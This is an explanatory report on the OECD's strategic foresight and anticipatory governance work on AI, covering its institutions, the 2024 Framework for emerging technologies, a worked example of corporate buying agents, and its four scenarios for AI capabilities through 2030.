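# Strategic foresight and anticipatory governance: the OECD's approach to emerging AI

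## What the OECD is, and what foresight and anticipatory governance mean

Strategic foresight is the structured study of several plausible futures to test and improve decisions made now. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, has practised it since the 1970s and has applied it to artificial intelligence since 2022. The OECD advises governments to prepare for more than one AI future, watch for early signs of change, and keep their rules adjustable. This advice is based on a wider idea, anticipatory governance, which means building the capacity to foresee and shape a technology's effects before they are settled.

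### How the OECD works

Twenty governments signed the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960), and the organisation began work the following year. It replaced a European body dating from the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. The OECD had 38 member countries in 2023. The Secretary-General chairs its governing body, the Council, which has one representative from each member country and one from the European Union.

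The Council works by consensus: under Article 6 of the Convention, decisions and recommendations need the mutual agreement of all members. A member that abstains does not stop the others, but the resulting act does not apply to it. No decision binds a member until that country has completed its own constitutional procedures. Because a single government can block a text, the rule favours wording that all members can accept, which may explain why an OECD document on a contested subject is mild.

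The OECD currently counts more than 300 committees, working parties and other bodies below its Council. In them, officials from national ministries compare policies, commission studies and negotiate standards. A Secretariat of more than 3,500 economists, lawyers, scientists and other staff does the daily work. The Convention forbids these staff to take instructions from any single government, but the committees collectively steer what they produce. In the trade and agriculture directorate, for example, member countries plan, review and release the analysis.

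The OECD's publications and legal instruments differ in how much authority they carry. Working papers carry the least and present their authors' views. *Foresight and Anticipatory Governance in Practice* (Prítyi, Docherty and Lavery, 2021) sets out lessons from national foresight offices, with a notice that its opinions are not necessarily the official views of member countries. Formal legal instruments carry more authority, and the OECD counts more than 500 of them since 1961. Governments most often use the Recommendation, which the Council adopts. It is not legally binding, but it carries political weight, and governments that adhere to it are expected to do their best to carry it out. The OECD AI Principles of 2019 are a Recommendation. Decisions of the Council and international agreements concluded within the OECD are binding but rare. The best known is probably the Anti-Bribery Convention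 of 1997.

Three parts of the Secretariat do most of the work on foresight and AI. The Strategic Foresight Unit is in the Office of the Secretary-General. The OECD says the unit runs scenario exercises with governments and outside experts, and that member countries oversee the results through the relevant committees. The Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, part of the public governance directorate, helps governments experiment with new ways of working. It also runs the programme on anticipatory innovation governance, which concerns the structures that let governments explore possible futures and act on them. The OECD set out this approach in a 2020 paper.

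The OECD's AI expertise is in its directorate for science, technology and innovation. According to a 2023 OECD note, a committee on digital economy policy oversaw a Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance, which directed the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a team of analysts within the directorate. An informal network of outside experts, formed in 2020, advised both the working party and the analysts.

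### Foresight, scenarios, weak signals and deep uncertainty

Strategic foresight means considering several possible futures to improve a decision now, without knowing which of them will happen. For example, a couple who run a café beside a ferry landing on an island might have to decide whether to sign a ten-year lease. They might ask how they would feel about the lease if the ferry kept running, if a bridge replaced it, or if a hotel group bought the harbour. They might then ask the landlord for a clause that lets them leave after four years.

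The OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, defines foresight as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures in order to inform decision-making". *Futures and foresight*, from the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, defines it as an organisation's ability to perceive, make sense of and act on ideas about change. The 2019 guide names the usual methods. Horizon scanning looks for signs of change in the present. Megatrends analysis follows large shifts that cut across many areas of policy. Back-casting starts from a future that people want or fear and works backwards to the steps that would lead to it or away from it.

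A scenario is a coherent account of one plausible future, usually given without a probability. In one scenario for the café, the bridge opens, day-trippers drive straight past the harbour to the beach, and the café survives on islanders and a winter trade in hot lunches. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, such as a 3 per cent rise in bookings next summer. A competent forecaster gives odds for several outcomes, as a weather service does with rain, so the 2019 guide is too narrow when it describes forecasting as the attempt to predict a single correct version of the future. Forecasts and scenarios still differ in purpose. The couple want the forecast to be accurate, but the scenario is useful if it changes what they ask of the landlord, even if nobody ever builds the bridge.

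The two also depend on each other. In *The Role of the OECD in International Foresight* (2015), Angela Wilkinson, then a foresight specialist at the OECD, wrote that "any forecast, in effect, assumes a scenario". The forecast of a 3 per cent rise, for example, assumes that the ferry still runs. She complained that relying on forecasts gives officials an excuse to wait until they know more. The OECD uses both, and its Strategic Foresight Unit runs collective forecasting exercises to help governments judge how probable a disruption is.

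A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may become important. Suppose the ferry company starts hiring its winter crew on three-month contracts instead of permanent ones. It may have heard something about the bridge, or it may be having a bad year. The sign is useful because it comes early, but that is also why it is hard to interpret. By the time its meaning is clear, the lease will probably have been signed.

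Deep uncertainty is a stronger notion than ordinary doubt. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, researchers at the American research organisation RAND, gave it its usual form in 2003, and later work such as *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* cites them for it. In the wording of RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, it exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, any of the following:

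1. the model, meaning how the main forces in the situation act on one another;
2. the probabilities to attach to the important unknowns;
3. the value to place on the possible outcomes.

The three often come together, but one is enough. A roulette player faces none of them, because the wheel is simple, the odds are known, and more money is better than less. The café owners face all three. They cannot tell whether the ferry brings their customers or the café helps to fill the ferry. No island nearby has ever had a bridge, so there is no record to estimate the odds from. One of them wants a bigger income, while the other wants quiet winters.

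Under such conditions, decision-makers can't make a rational choice in the usual way, by weighting each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the best average. The alternative is to look for an option that turns out tolerably in most of the futures considered, like the lease with a way out.

### The Collingridge dilemma and anticipatory governance

Technology also poses a problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge, the British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to steer, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are visible, firms, laws and habits have formed around it, and steering it is slow and expensive. Around 1900 a city could easily have kept cars out of its centre, had anyone foreseen traffic jams, smog and suburbs. By 1970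 everyone could see these effects, but people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

Collingridge doubted that better prediction would solve the problem. He preferred choices that people could easily reverse if they proved wrong, and technologies that could still be changed after they had spread. The academic idea of anticipatory governance keeps his concern with flexibility but gives foresight a larger role. David Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, developed it largely through work on nanotechnology. He described a capacity spread across society, in which scientists, social scientists and the public consider where a line of research may lead while there is still time to influence it. Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, approached the problem from inside government. He asked how to make long-range thinking part of the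 daily work of a White House, where urgent matters push out everything else.

The OECD's use of the term is closer to Fuerth's, and its 2019 guide cites him on this point. The guide defines anticipatory governance as routinely building foresight into all of a government's work, from policy analysis through consultation to the decision itself. This definition concerns how government works and does not mention technology. The guide warns against leaving foresight to a few specialists or treating it as a series of one-off projects. It calls for demand from the top of government, trained staff, at least one central unit, ways to bring foresight into ordinary policy work, and feedback.

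Prítyi and colleagues describe how some governments do this. In Finland, each new government produces a report on the future, which takes about two years and involves parliament. Canada has a central foresight organisation, Policy Horizons Canada, with more than 40 full-time staff, who report to a committee of the country's most senior civil servants. Estonia's parliament has a Foresight Centre that returns to its old scenarios after some years to compare them with what happened, which few others seem to do. These accounts rest on interviews with practitioners, who are not a representative sample, as Prítyi and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews show how foresight offices come to last, but they are weak evidence on whether countries with such offices make better decisions.

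### From Interfutures to artificial intelligence

The OECD's first large exercise of this kind was Interfutures. Ministers created it in May 1975 at the request of the Japanese government, and the Toyota and Ford foundations and the German Marshall Fund paid for part of it. Jacques Lesourne, a French engineer and systems analyst, directed a team of some forty consultants. The historian Jenny Andersson (2019) used the OECD's archives to reconstruct the project in *The future of the Western world*, and describes it as an answer to two rival pictures of the future. One was *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, which used a computer model of the world to argue that growth would run into physical limits. The Club had roots in the OECD's own science policy committee. The other was developing countries' demand at the United Nations for a New International Economic Order that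 would give them a larger share of industry and control over their own raw materials.

Interfutures used scenarios partly in reaction to such models, which Lesourne thought deterministic. One scenario had high growth and social harmony in the West, with new export markets for poorer countries. Another had low growth and unrest. A third had open confrontation between the West and the Third World. The OECD published the results in the 425-page *Facing the future* (1979). In *The Interfutures Study of 1979 Revisited*, Hérault calls the volume a landmark in the history of foresight for its ambition and its reliance on qualitative scenarios.

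Andersson is more suspicious and argues that the scenarios were also a means of persuasion. The project's papers describe giving the public a constructive vision of the future so that governments could carry through long-term policies, largely meaning freer markets and limits on the growth of the welfare state. Her evidence of what the planners intended is strong, since it comes from their own drafts, but the planners' influence is harder to establish. Several member governments complained about the message, and one of the consultants later recalled that they distrusted such a long time span. Still, the episode shows that avoiding predictions does not make scenarios neutral, because somebody chooses which futures are plausible and which of them looks attractive.

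The OECD then created a standing programme, the International Futures Programme, in 1990, according to its *International Futures Programme (IFP) publications and studies*. Wilkinson puts the launch at the end of that decade, but the OECD's own date is safer. The programme studied subjects such as air transport, the future of families, and the economic uses of space. Wilkinson writes that by the end of 2010 foresight had spread through the directorates and now needed coordinating. Secretary-General Angel Gurría then ordered an upgrade, which included a shared system for horizon scanning. In November 2014, more than 40 government foresight experts met at the OECD to compare methods. By October 2020, the Strategic Foresight Unit was leading this community. The OECD records that more than 200 practitioners from 38 countries attended that month's meeting, where they discussed drafts of a set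 of global scenarios for 2035.

The OECD was already working on AI futures before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but the release seems to have made that work urgent and permanent. The OECD's *AI Futures* lists a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on AI in 2032, held in January 2022, and a discussion of emerging AI risks that October. Events became more frequent in 2023, with a session on AI foresight in March, a forum on foresight and generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like on request) in April, a roundtable of experts on generative AI in May, and the first meeting of a standing Expert Group on AI Futures on 13 July.

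The AI observatory and the Strategic Foresight Unit run the group jointly. Its first co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about losing control of advanced AI, Francesca Rossi of IBM, and Michael Schönstein, a German government official responsible for foresight. In 2023 its remit covered the milestones to expect in advanced AI, the benefits and risks over the medium and long term, and policies to shape the outcome. It also included artificial general intelligence, which the OECD described as the stage at which AI could exceed human-level intelligence across a broad range of activities. Members met for ninety minutes every six to eight weeks, under a rule that lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it, and in November 2023 they did a scenario exercise.

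The Strategic Foresight Unit also contributed expertise to the OECD's 2024 framework for governing emerging technologies. The unit now has outside advisers for its own work. In February 2025, at a conference on safe and ethical AI, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann announced an Expert Group on Strategic Foresight with two co-chairs and ten members, according to the McGuinness Institute, a New Zealand think tank.

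## The OECD's case for preparing for several futures

The OECD's advice on AI starts from the premise that nobody can confidently predict how the technology will develop. *Steering AI's Future* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), a paper for the OECD's working party on AI governance, describes AI's long-term effects as "still largely unknown and intensely debated". Better forecasts may reduce this uncertainty but won't remove it, and a government that waits until the effects are clear may no longer be able to change them. The OECD therefore wants governments to build a lasting ability to notice change early, try out responses, and correct them.

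### Acting before there is proof of harm

The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) presents the release of generative AI as one reason to prepare for several futures, because the range of things the technology could do surprised many people. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported from the Paris meeting where science ministers endorsed the Framework that few if any governments had foreseen it. Laboratories had been publishing papers on such systems for years, and if officials overlooked a technology that was developing in public view, they will probably overlook others.

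Timing is another reason to prepare, because of Collingridge's dilemma. By the time a technology's harms appear in accident statistics or court judgments, many people have a reason to leave things as they are. Paweł Świeboda, who works on neurotechnology at a Brussels think tank, told Science|Business that governments could still get ahead of devices that read brain activity, but that this opportunity "was arguably missed with respect to AI".

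A government that acts only on proof has also decided in advance to let developers' plans stand until somebody is hurt, because nobody can have proof about something that has not happened yet. That may be the right decision for a harmless product but is a bad one for a dangerous product, and at the start nobody knows which kind of product it is.

The same uncertainty is also a reason against early bans. The OECD expects emerging technologies to bring large gains in health, energy and food production, and it wants governance to both stimulate innovation and manage risks. If a government set strict limits to guard against one feared future and a different one arrived, it would have given up those gains for nothing.

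The OECD does not quantify this argument, but a hypothetical example with numbers can illustrate it. Suppose a government has three ways to handle a new kind of software, and measures lost benefits, damage and staff costs in the same unit.

| Policy | Cost if the software proves harmless | Cost if it proves harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict it now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for proof | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare and adjust | 2 | 17 |

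Let p be the probability that the software proves harmful. Restricting costs 10 whatever happens, waiting costs 100p on average, and preparing costs 2 + 15p. Preparing costs less than waiting if p is above about 2.4 per cent, and less than restricting if p is below about 53 per cent. This makes preparing attractive under deep uncertainty, because a minister who puts p at 5 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 50 per cent can agree to prepare without settling who is right.

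The result depends heavily on the 17 in the bottom row, which is right only if officials notice the harm early and their correction works. If the damage comes so fast that preparing still leaves a total cost of 82, the average cost of preparing becomes 2 + 80p, and no value of p makes it the choice with the lowest average cost. The OECD's argument therefore depends both on uncertainty and on governments being able to notice and correct harm in time. Most of the OECD's recommendations are meant to build that ability.

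### Anticipatory innovation governance

Tõnurist and Hanson's *Anticipatory innovation governance* (2020), written for the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, defines the concept as the structures and mechanisms that allow and promote anticipatory innovation in the public sector, alongside other kinds of innovation. A short note from the same programme, the OECD's *Anticipatory Innovation Governance* (2020), argues that this approach is needed because today's problems have become too complex for linear policymaking, in which a ministry defines a problem, chooses a solution, legislates, and evaluates the result some years later. That process works if the problem does not change in the meantime. The note lists obstacles including uncertainty, the pace of change, problems with many causes, short-termism and a general avoidance of risk.

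Unlike ordinary foresight, anticipatory innovation ends in action. If a tax office expects taxpayers to let software file their returns, a foresight team might write three scenarios and present them to management. With anticipatory innovation, the office might also let two hundred volunteers file by software this spring, see which boxes on the form cause trouble, and change the form before the next year. The OECD (2021) calls foresight a critical driver of this work, but puts the emphasis on "acting in the present with a future mindset".

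The OECD also separates anticipation from resilience, the ability to absorb a shock with the means at hand. Governments need both. A tax office needs resilience to cope when its computers fail in the last week of filing, and anticipation to explore what might replace tax forms if they are disappearing altogether. The OECD adds that anticipation should deal with long-term uncertainty rather than with risks whose odds officials know and can budget for.

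The programme divides what a government needs into two parts. One of these, agency, covers whatever lets officials explore possible futures. Its mechanisms include exploring alternatives, data and measurement, sense-making (working out together what a sign of change might mean), tools and methods, organisational capacity, and institutional structures such as a foresight unit. In the tax office, agency means somebody has the training and time to run the trial, and a way to record what went wrong.

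The authorising environment covers whatever lets the organisation act on what its officials find. Mark Moore, a scholar of public management at Harvard, popularised the term for the politicians, courts, interest groups and others whose consent a public manager needs. Its mechanisms include handling vested interests and cognitive biases, public interest and participation, networks and partnerships, legitimacy, evidence and evaluation, and learning loops, which carry the results of a trial back to people who can change the policy. If forty of the two hundred returns come out wrong, the tax office needs a minister who will defend the trial, an auditor who accepts that trials sometimes fail, and a way to get the result to whoever drafts the form.

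Agency and authority are of little use without each other. Officials who have agency but no authority write reports that nobody acts on, and an untrained office that a minister orders to innovate just renames the old policy. The distinction is useful mainly for finding out which of the two is missing. Tõnurist and Hanson present an emerging framework with questions for further research, so their paper can't show that governments organised in this way do better. The OECD later tried the model with the Finnish government.

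### The 2024 Framework

The Framework that ministers endorsed in April 2024 applies similar ideas to technology policy. The OECD's science and technology side wrote it for science ministries, regulators, foresight units and agencies responsible for health, the environment and the economy. It recommends that they shift from managing a technology's risks to "getting ahead" of its development by taking part earlier, when public bodies set research agendas, draw up roadmaps and decide what to fund. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation.

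How a government applies the Framework depends on the state of the technology. The OECD contrasts quantum computing, where benefits and dangers are still mostly speculative, with synthetic biology, where industrial production has begun. For AI, principles already exist and regulation is under way, so the work may mostly be to fill gaps and co-ordinate. This is a modest aim, given that the Framework's main example of surprise comes from AI.

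Perset and colleagues matched the five elements to existing AI instruments, most of them the OECD's own. They did not measure whether any instrument changed what companies or governments do. They acknowledge that they draw primarily on the OECD's experience and that much remains to be done.

**Guiding values.** The Framework starts from values that liberal democracies share, such as human rights, safety and equity, and governments are meant to develop more specific ones for each technology. These values should shape a technology from the time research agendas are set. For AI, Perset and colleagues point to the OECD AI Principles, which include five values for everyone who builds or uses AI and five recommendations to governments. The OECD updated them in May 2024. The European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations all use the OECD's definition of an AI system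 in their own rules or guidance. This shows that the OECD has influenced the vocabulary of AI policy, but adopting a definition doesn't necessarily change anyone's conduct. The OECD also keeps a catalogue of tools for putting the Principles into practice, because developers have trouble finding out which tools exist and even more trouble finding out which ones work.

The OECD uses "strategic intelligence" to mean usable knowledge that helps policymakers understand what a technology may do and how it may develop. The Framework's sequence is to identify, diagnose and assess. David Winickoff, an OECD official, explained these steps in *Realising the Transformative Potential of Technology* in September 2023, when the Framework was still a draft. In his account, horizon scanning comes first. Analysts look across all early-stage technologies for signs that one of them is becoming a concern or an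 opportunity, rank the changes by urgency or likely impact, and work out what the most important ones could mean for the economy and society.

A technology that stands out then gets a preliminary diagnosis. The final Framework speaks of six dimensions, and Winickoff's slides on the draft name them:

1. uncertainty;
2. risk;
3. social licence, meaning how far society accepts the technology;
4. the pace at which it is emerging;
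5. its strategic importance;
6. governance gaps, meaning places where existing rules do not reach.

The diagnosis should show how worried officials ought to be and whether they need to do more. If they do, a deeper appraisal follows, using tools matched to the dimensions. Forecasting gives an idea of how fast the technology is developing. Foresight sets out alternative futures, which informs judgements about social licence and strategic importance. Technology assessment, which studies a technology's wider effects and draws on the views of those involved, can reveal governance gaps. Early risk assessment tests whether existing ways of measuring risk still fit, and scanning a single field can reduce uncertainty by collecting experts' expectations.

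The order makes sense because no government can fully study every invention. The OECD has since published a primer on these tools, which SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* summarises. In the primer's account of the policy cycle, horizon scanning helps a ministry define its aims but is of limited use in designing policy, where foresight and technology assessment help more. For AI, Perset and colleagues offer two examples of strategic intelligence: the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects press reports of harm, and the Expert Group on AI Futures.

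**Stakeholder engagement.** The Framework recommends that governments consult early, when people can still influence the technology, and stop loud vested interests from dominating. Perset and colleagues sort the OECD's own efforts by how much say they give to outsiders. Some only inform people, such as a weekly blog and a LinkedIn community of more than 30 000 members. Others ask for views but leave the decision with the OECD, such as public consultations on how to classify AI systems and how to measure a country's computing capacity. Collaboration gives outsiders more say, and the paper's examples are the working party on AI governance, the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative that joined forces with the OECD in July 2024) and a network of over 400 experts. Most of these channels probably reach people who already work on AI, and suppliers or clerks whose jobs an AI system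 changes have few ways to take part.

**Agile regulation** is the OECD's term for rules designed to be reviewed and changed. The Framework recommends regular reassessment, trials in regulatory sandboxes, rules that fix an outcome and leave the method open, and non-binding instruments such as standards and codes of conduct to complement the law. A 2021 OECD Recommendation had already asked governments to regulate in this way. For AI, Perset and colleagues add technical standards and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which date from 1976. Under those guidelines, a company should check its own operations and its business partners for harm, and act on what it finds. This applies to the whole chain, from the firms that label data to the investors. In 2023, for example, Norway's sovereign wealth fund said it would ask the companies it holds shares in to show accountability and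 risk management in their use of AI.

The paper acknowledges that standards have weak points. Incompatible standards can multiply and raise costs. Some standards depend on ways of measuring qualities such as explainability that may not exist yet or that experts have not agreed on. A rule that requires a particular outcome is hard to enforce if nobody can measure that outcome.

AI products cross borders more easily than laws do, so the Framework recommends that governments share analysis and develop common norms. Perset and colleagues list many such efforts, including the G7's voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the 2023 safety summit in Britain, and an agreement between the OECD and the United Nations to work together on regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities. Rivalry between countries is the obvious obstacle to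 co-operation. Science|Business quotes a warning in the Framework that growing competition could put "downward pressure" on controls, and reports that China took part in the Paris meeting below ministerial level and did not endorse the text.

### Buying agents, taken through the five elements

An example makes the Framework easier to judge. Suppose companies begin to buy from one another through software agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A furniture maker's agent monitors the company's timber stock, negotiates with the agents of several sawmills, signs a contract and pays, without an employee reviewing the order first.

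The economics ministry would begin with values. The OECD AI Principles include accountability, but for buying agents this could mean that a named manager answers for every contract, or that the company pays for its agent's mistakes. The Framework recommends a forum where companies, suppliers, unions and lawyers debate such questions. The forum should produce a short statement of what the values mean in this case and which take priority when they conflict. If the ministry skips the ranking, the furniture maker will cite efficiency and the sawmill will cite transparency from the same document.

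A foresight unit might have picked up early signs, such as an insurer adding a question about agents to its forms, or a small court hearing a dispute about an order that nobody remembers placing. The unit and the competition authority would then make the diagnosis together. The questions in the table are one reading of Winickoff's six headings, and the answers are only plausible ones.

| Dimension | Question about the buying agents | Plausible answer |
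|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Can anyone predict how they behave in large numbers? | Hardly, since agents of rival firms react to one another |
| Risk | Who could lose money? | Firms with bad orders, and customers if the agents settle on high prices |
| Social licence | Do the people affected accept them? | Unclear, because nobody has asked the small sawmills |
| Pace | How fast could they spread? | Fast, since a firm needs no new factory to start |
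| Strategic importance | What would the country lose without them? | Perhaps a lot, if foreign competitors trade more cheaply |
| Governance gaps | Which laws fit badly? | Contract law on mistakes, and competition law, which looks for an agreement between firms |

Answers like these would justify a full appraisal. The foresight unit could write three scenarios. In the first, agents handle only routine orders. In the second, they conduct most of the trade between firms. In the third, a chain of mistaken orders bankrupts several sawmills, and companies switch their agents off. The unit would then report which rules would work in all three. A duty to log each agent's decisions probably would, but a detailed licence for the products on sale today would probably be out of date in the second scenario before the ministry issued it.

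Software vendors will come to the consultation without an invitation, so the ministry should focus on reaching the owners of small sawmills, who are busy, and bookkeepers, who will find the errors. These owners and bookkeepers may raise problems the experts missed, for instance that agents place orders overnight and cancel them by morning, after the sawmill has cut the wood. The ministry should then list these problems and what it did about each one.

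Then the regulator would write a rule. An outcome-based version might require a company to show within a day who authorised its agent and what spending limit it had, but let the company choose how. The regulator could test this with a few volunteers in a sandbox. Meanwhile, a standards body would agree on a format for the logs, company boards would check their own agents, and banks would question vendors closely before lending to them. The rule should carry a review date, and the regulator needs to keep its staff long enough to carry out the review.

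If a Polish furniture maker buys from a Swedish sawmill, the sawmill's lawyers need to be able to read the Polish company's AI agent logs. Trade ministries and the OECD's working party would have to agree on a definition of an agent and a common format for the logs. Their first agreement would probably be non-binding. Without any agreement, vendors might register wherever the rules were weakest.

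The government now has a ranked statement of values, a diagnosis, three scenarios, a list of complaints, a trial rule and a draft standard. These are all useful, and most governments would have fewer of them, but nobody has yet decided whether an agent may sign a ten-million-euro contract without a human check.

### Transformative AI and the decision left open

The Framework treats AI as one emerging technology alongside quantum computing, neurotechnology and others. It does not separately address transformative AI, meaning AI that changes economies and societies on the scale of the industrial revolution. Perset and colleagues go a little further, calling work on the future essential for understanding and shaping AI's possible long-term effects. They rely here on the Expert Group on AI Futures.

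That group reviewed the literature, held expert discussions and took public comments. It collected 21 potential benefits of future AI, 38 potential risks and 66 possible policies, and then chose ten of each as priorities. Several of the chosen risks also feature in the debate on transformative AI. Companies may race to release systems without investing enough in safety, developers may lack adequate methods of aligning AI systems with human preferences and values, and a few companies or countries may gather too much power. The group also lists the risk that institutions fail to keep up with AI, which would mean that the OECD's own approach had failed. The lists reflect the concerns of informed people and don't include estimates of how likely the risks are.

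The priority policies include clearer rules on liability, required or encouraged disclosure of information about some AI systems, steps to moderate the race between developers, and approaches to restrict or prevent certain "red line" uses. An "agile" approach that prepares for several futures can therefore include fixed limits, and a government could adopt some now because they make sense in every future it considers. But the group asks governments only to "consider" red lines, and does not specify in its shortlist where to draw them.

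Transformative AI strengthens the OECD's case against waiting for proof, because the stakes are larger and the disagreement is deeper. But it weakens another part of the argument. If AI changed an economy within a few years, officials would have less time to notice and correct problems, and some harms might be irreversible. In the invented figures above, both the cost of waiting and the cost of preparing when things go badly would rise. The OECD's texts make a good case that preparing is better than doing nothing, but they do much less to show that it would be enough.

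Winickoff's slides also leave the deciding step open. They state that appraisal "does not involve decision making" but informs decisions, including about when to trigger certain tools or levels of governance. The preliminary diagnosis is supposed to help officials decide whether further action is needed, but the slides give no scale or weights for the six dimensions and no level at which a government must act. Given the same diagnosis of the buying agents, one minister could ban the agents from signing contracts and another could order a further study, and both would have followed the sequence correctly.

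There are fair reasons for this. Ministers and parliaments have the power to decide, and the OECD works by consensus among countries that weigh safety and growth differently. *Shaping technology development through anticipation and governance*, an OECD notice for a conference session, describes the Framework as a resource to help people deliberate. AI has also moved so fast that a numerical threshold written in 2024 might have looked outdated by 2026.

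Still, the gap matters more here than it would in most policy guides, because the OECD's case is about time. A government with no agreed threshold starts arguing about what a warning means only after it arrives, and by then companies have built their business around the technology. The two halves of anticipatory innovation governance do not close the gap either, since an authorising environment makes a decision possible but does not determine which one to take or when. The OECD has found that governments do not use anticipatory governance systematically. *Towards anticipatory governance*, an OECD working paper with guidance for public organisations, adds that the processes governments do have are poorly connected with policymaking.

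## The OECD's four scenarios for AI in 2030

In February 2026 the OECD followed its own advice to prepare for a range of AI futures and published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four courses the technology could take by the middle of 2030. Progress could stall at about the level of 2025, slow down, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate until AI systems match people at most or all mental work. The paper treats all four as plausible and gives none of them a probability, a choice that many forecasters would dispute. It does attach numbers to each scenario, and later measurements have already passed some of them.

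### How the authors built the scenarios

Hamish Hobbs of the Strategic Foresight Unit drafted the working paper with colleagues from the unit and the OECD's AI division. They used evidence available up to October 2025, including the research literature, expert interviews and past trends. As a supplement, they extrapolated the trends to 2030 to make the scenarios concrete.

The team interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics. Eight work at universities in Europe, Asia and the Americas, among them Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley, and the ninth works at the AI Security Institute in Britain. The team asked how well the best systems would perform by 2030, what they would still be unable to do, and when, if ever, AI would outperform people at most things with little or no human help. The performance they expected matched the slowing and continuing scenarios,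 but all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some thought superintelligence plausible by 2030, and others doubted that AI would match people even within decades.

Nine interviews can show what experts disagree about, but not how common each opinion is. The paper lists none of the nine interviewees as working for a company that builds the most advanced models, where staff see new systems months before the public does. The Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios, and the authors then revised them. Russell was one of the group's first co-chairs, so its review was not a fully independent check on the interviews.

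### Nine abilities on a five-point scale

Hobbs and colleagues used the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, released in June 2025, to describe what AI can do in each scenario. According to the OECD, more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years. They compare AI with people on nine abilities, each scored on a five-level scale where level 5 means performance equivalent to a human's. Each score is based on several dimensions. For creativity, these are the value and novelty of what a system produces, how well it adapts, whether it produced the result intentionally, and whether it can judge its own work.

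The table gives the OECD's scores for the best systems of late 2024 and the scores that Hobbs and colleagues suggest for 2030. They call the 2030 scores hypothetical.

| Ability | Late 2024 | 2030, stalls | 2030, slows | 2030, continues | 2030, accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
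| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A one-level rise in an AI ability can make a large practical difference. Metacognition, for example, is the ability to monitor one's own reasoning and notice when it has gone wrong. In a variant of the stalling scenario, raising metacognition alone from level 2 to level 3 lets software agents reliably run simple errands on a computer. In a variant of the slowing scenario, the same rise in the two physical abilities lets robots finish a multi-step job while the light, weather or clutter around them changes.

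However, the scores do not show improvements of less than a full level. The starting scores were also about a year old when evidence collection ended. The paper reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but its baseline for problem solving is still the score of 2 from late 2024.

The OECD does not seem to have published new scores since. Its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* still describes the indicators as a beta version and makes keeping them up to date a priority for 2026. The OECD has extended the indicators with a technical volume on the method, which includes a draft tenth indicator, for consciousness, that it left out of the first release. OECD (2026) maps the indicators to occupations. Office and administrative jobs come closest to what AI can already do, according to Digital Watch's *New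 OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Without new scores, a government cannot use the OECD's own scale to tell which of the four scenarios the world is in.

### The four futures

If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 resemble those of 2025, with more convenient applications built around them. They have broad knowledge and quickly finish short, clearly defined tasks, but they still make things up. People have to write detailed instructions, supply the background and check the results. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Progress might stall because developers reach technical limits, investors leave, or a cautious public holds the technology back. Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons to doubt a complete stop.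 Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and it would be odd if such discoveries ended.

In the slowing scenario, AI systems can do well-defined work that takes a person hours or days, and can usefully assist with anything done on a computer. People still define the tasks and review the important decisions. A comparable case is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until the easy finds ran out. Cost is a strong reason to think AI progress could slow too. Each numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about a hundred times more computing than the last, and accounts from people involved in GPT-4.5 suggest that its size brought less improvement than they had hoped. Developers have also trained models to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers, but this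 works best in subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and may not carry over to other work.

In the continuing scenario, AI improves as much from 2025 to 2030 as it did from 2020 to 2025. People set a broad direction, and AI systems then work largely alone on digital projects that would take a professional about a month. They learn on the job to some extent, through large working memories and frequent retraining. Robots do some complicated work outside factories and warehouses. The historical comparison is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on a chip about every two years for five decades. The paper cites an estimate that developers could keep enlarging their training runs at the current pace until 2030, when a run could use 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-4's did. Electricity would probably start to limit them at about that point, because one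 such run might need 6 gigawatts. All the data centres in the United States used about 20 gigawatts at the time of the estimate.

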